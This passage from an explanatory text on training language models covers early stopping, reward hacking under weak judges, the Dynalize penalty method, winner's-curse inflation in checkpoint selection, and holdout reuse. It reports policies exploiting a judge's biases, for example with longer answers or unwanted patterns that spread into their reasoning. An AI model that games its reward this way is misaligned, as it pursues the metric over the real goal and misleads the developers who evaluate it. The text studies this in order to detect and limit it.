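The best checkpoint usually shows some reward hacking, as step 100 does in the cooked-rice example. The true metric peaks when the harm from new exploits starts to outweigh the benefit of new improvements, which can be long after the first exploit appears. Mahmoud and colleagues found substantial exploitation under the weak judge at the first checkpoint they could measure. If exploits start early, as Wang, Hao and colleagues found for biases in tone and word choice, there may be no checkpoint with most of the improvement and none of the hacking.

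Stopping early also can't raise the peak. The best HealthBench score under the weak judge was 0.293, while the strong judge's run reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Stopping exactly at the weak judge's peak would still have given a worse policy than running to the end with the strong judge. These were single runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the same limit follows from Gao and colleagues' formulas, in which the reward model's quality determines the height of the peak. Wang and colleagues make the general point in their survey that weaker optimization doesn't fix an unreliable reward.

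A developer who sees the metric turn down can try to repair the reward and continue training instead of stopping. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Dynalize. At intervals during training, a language model reads the policy's recent answers and writes penalties for undesirable behavior that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every new answer.

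In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. With the penalties, training could run longer and gave better final results. Without them, the unwanted patterns spread to most answers, and even to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. Retraining the reward model on the behaviors the method had found didn't remove the method's advantage. The method still relies on a language model to notice what has gone wrong, so it may miss the same exploits a held-out judge misses.

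### The luckiest of thirty checkpoints

Even an unbiased metric gives each checkpoint a slightly wrong score because it uses a limited sample of prompts. Choosing the highest score favors checkpoints whose scores happen to be too high on that sample. This is the same winner's curse that arises when choosing the highest-scoring answer.

Suppose a developer saves 30 checkpoints that are all equally good, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 1 point. A given checkpoint has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 2 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 30 does so is

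1 − 0.977^30 ≈ 50%

On average, the highest measured score among the 30 checkpoints is 2.04 points above that checkpoint's true score. The average gap is 1.54 points with 10 checkpoints and 2.51 with 100. If every checkpoint's true score is 30%, the developer will probably report about 32% and see a peak where there is none. Keeping that checkpoint does no harm in this case, but the reported improvement is false.

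*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) points out that models adapted from the same base often succeed and fail on the same prompts, so the errors in checkpoints' scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.7, the excess falls from 2.04 points to 2.04 × √(1 − 0.7), or about 1.1. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint therefore reduces the excess but doesn't remove it.

Each peak that Yang and colleagues report is the highest of about 30 evaluations. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a made-up figure as before, the standard error is about 0.8 points on HealthBench-Hard and 1.3 on ResearchQA. With the same correlation of 0.7, luck could account for roughly 0.9 of the 3 points between the medical peak and the late average, and for 1.5 of the 17 points in science. The science decline is clearly real, and the medical one probably is too, though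 it is likely to be smaller than 3 points.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 completed training runs, each with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. They repeatedly split the test questions in half and chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 percentage points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34), so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

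In an analysis of 60 mathematics runs, choosing checkpoints with about 300 validation examples instead of 32 improved accuracy on independent test questions by 0.32 points. But even with the larger sets, the gain over keeping the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing by the probability the model assigned to the reference answers was 0.70 points worse than not choosing at all, so selection can do harm when the metric doesn't track the real goal.

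These runs trained models to imitate example answers, so there was no judge to exploit and less reason to expect a late decline. They show what selection achieves when checkpoints barely differ. They aren't evidence against stopping early in a run like the one on ResearchQA, where checkpoints differed by more than 20 points. A developer can distinguish the two cases by comparing the height of the peak with the margin of error. When neighboring checkpoints are nearly tied, averaging each score with its neighbors' before choosing reduces the influence of a single lucky result.

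### A fresh final test

Developers can correct for an inflated winning score by choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts and measuring it with another. The second set played no part in the choice, so its score is right on average. In the example with 30 equal checkpoints, the winner scores about 32% on the first set and, on average, 30% on the second. Developers need to run the second set only on the chosen checkpoint and any models they want to compare it with, such as the untrained policy or the last checkpoint.

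A fresh test isn't always necessary. Chen and Li consider a developer who has chosen a checkpoint and later wants to know whether an update improves on it. The checkpoint's lucky score makes the update look worse, so reusing the old prompts tends to block updates rather than approve bad ones. If the checkpoint's score is 2 points too high and an update that is really 1 point better is scored accurately, the update appears 1 point worse.

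Reusing the old scores also saves grading. With 256 new gradings, the developer can compare the two models on 256 old prompts, because the old model's answers to them are already graded. On fresh prompts both models need grading, so 256 gradings cover only 128 prompts. Chen and Li give a test that, when an update is no better than the old model, approves it at most 5% of the time, even if the checkpoints' errors are correlated. The test requires that answers are scored as right or wrong and that the update's design didn't depend on the old prompts.

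The protection disappears if the question is whether further training has made the policy worse. A peak score that was high by chance then exaggerates the decline, and the developer may stop a run that was still level or improving. Early stopping depends on the answer to this question, so it benefits most from a second measurement of the apparent peak.

### How repeated selection makes a judge part of training

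A developer usually uses the held-out judge's scores to make more than one choice, such as which checkpoint to keep, then which learning rate and which version of the rubric to use in later runs. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* why this undermines held-out data. A score is a fair estimate only if the model doesn't depend on the data used to compute it. Each choice based on the scores, including when to stop, passes some information about that data into the model.

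The number of possible outcomes roughly limits how much selection can inflate a score. If the errors are normally distributed, the score of the best of N candidates overstates its quality by at most √(2 log N) standard errors on average. For one choice among 30 checkpoints, this limit is 2.6. Ten successive choices among 30, each depending on the one before, allow 30^10 different paths and raise the limit to about 8.2. Most developers will stay far below this limit, which assumes the judge's scores are used in the most damaging way possible. But the scores are much weaker evidence after they have guided ten rounds of decisions than after one.

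Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout that reveals less information about the held-out data. The developer can consult that data only through a program, which compares results on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, the program only confirms the training result. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. This lets the developer ask many more questions before the answers become unreliable.

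Thresholdout and fresh prompts both protect against choosing a checkpoint that scored well by chance on particular prompts, but not against the judge's systematic errors. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good, but one writes longer answers and the held-out judge scores long answers too highly. A developer who selects by the judge's scores will pick the checkpoint with longer answers, and its score will be too high on fresh prompts as well. If the developer also uses the judge to choose learning rates and rubrics, each round favors settings that produce long answers, so the policy ends up partly optimized for the judge's errors even though no gradient ever comes from the judge.

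The final test therefore needs a different judge as well as different prompts. In their work on research plans, Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help choose the checkpoint and human experts to test it.
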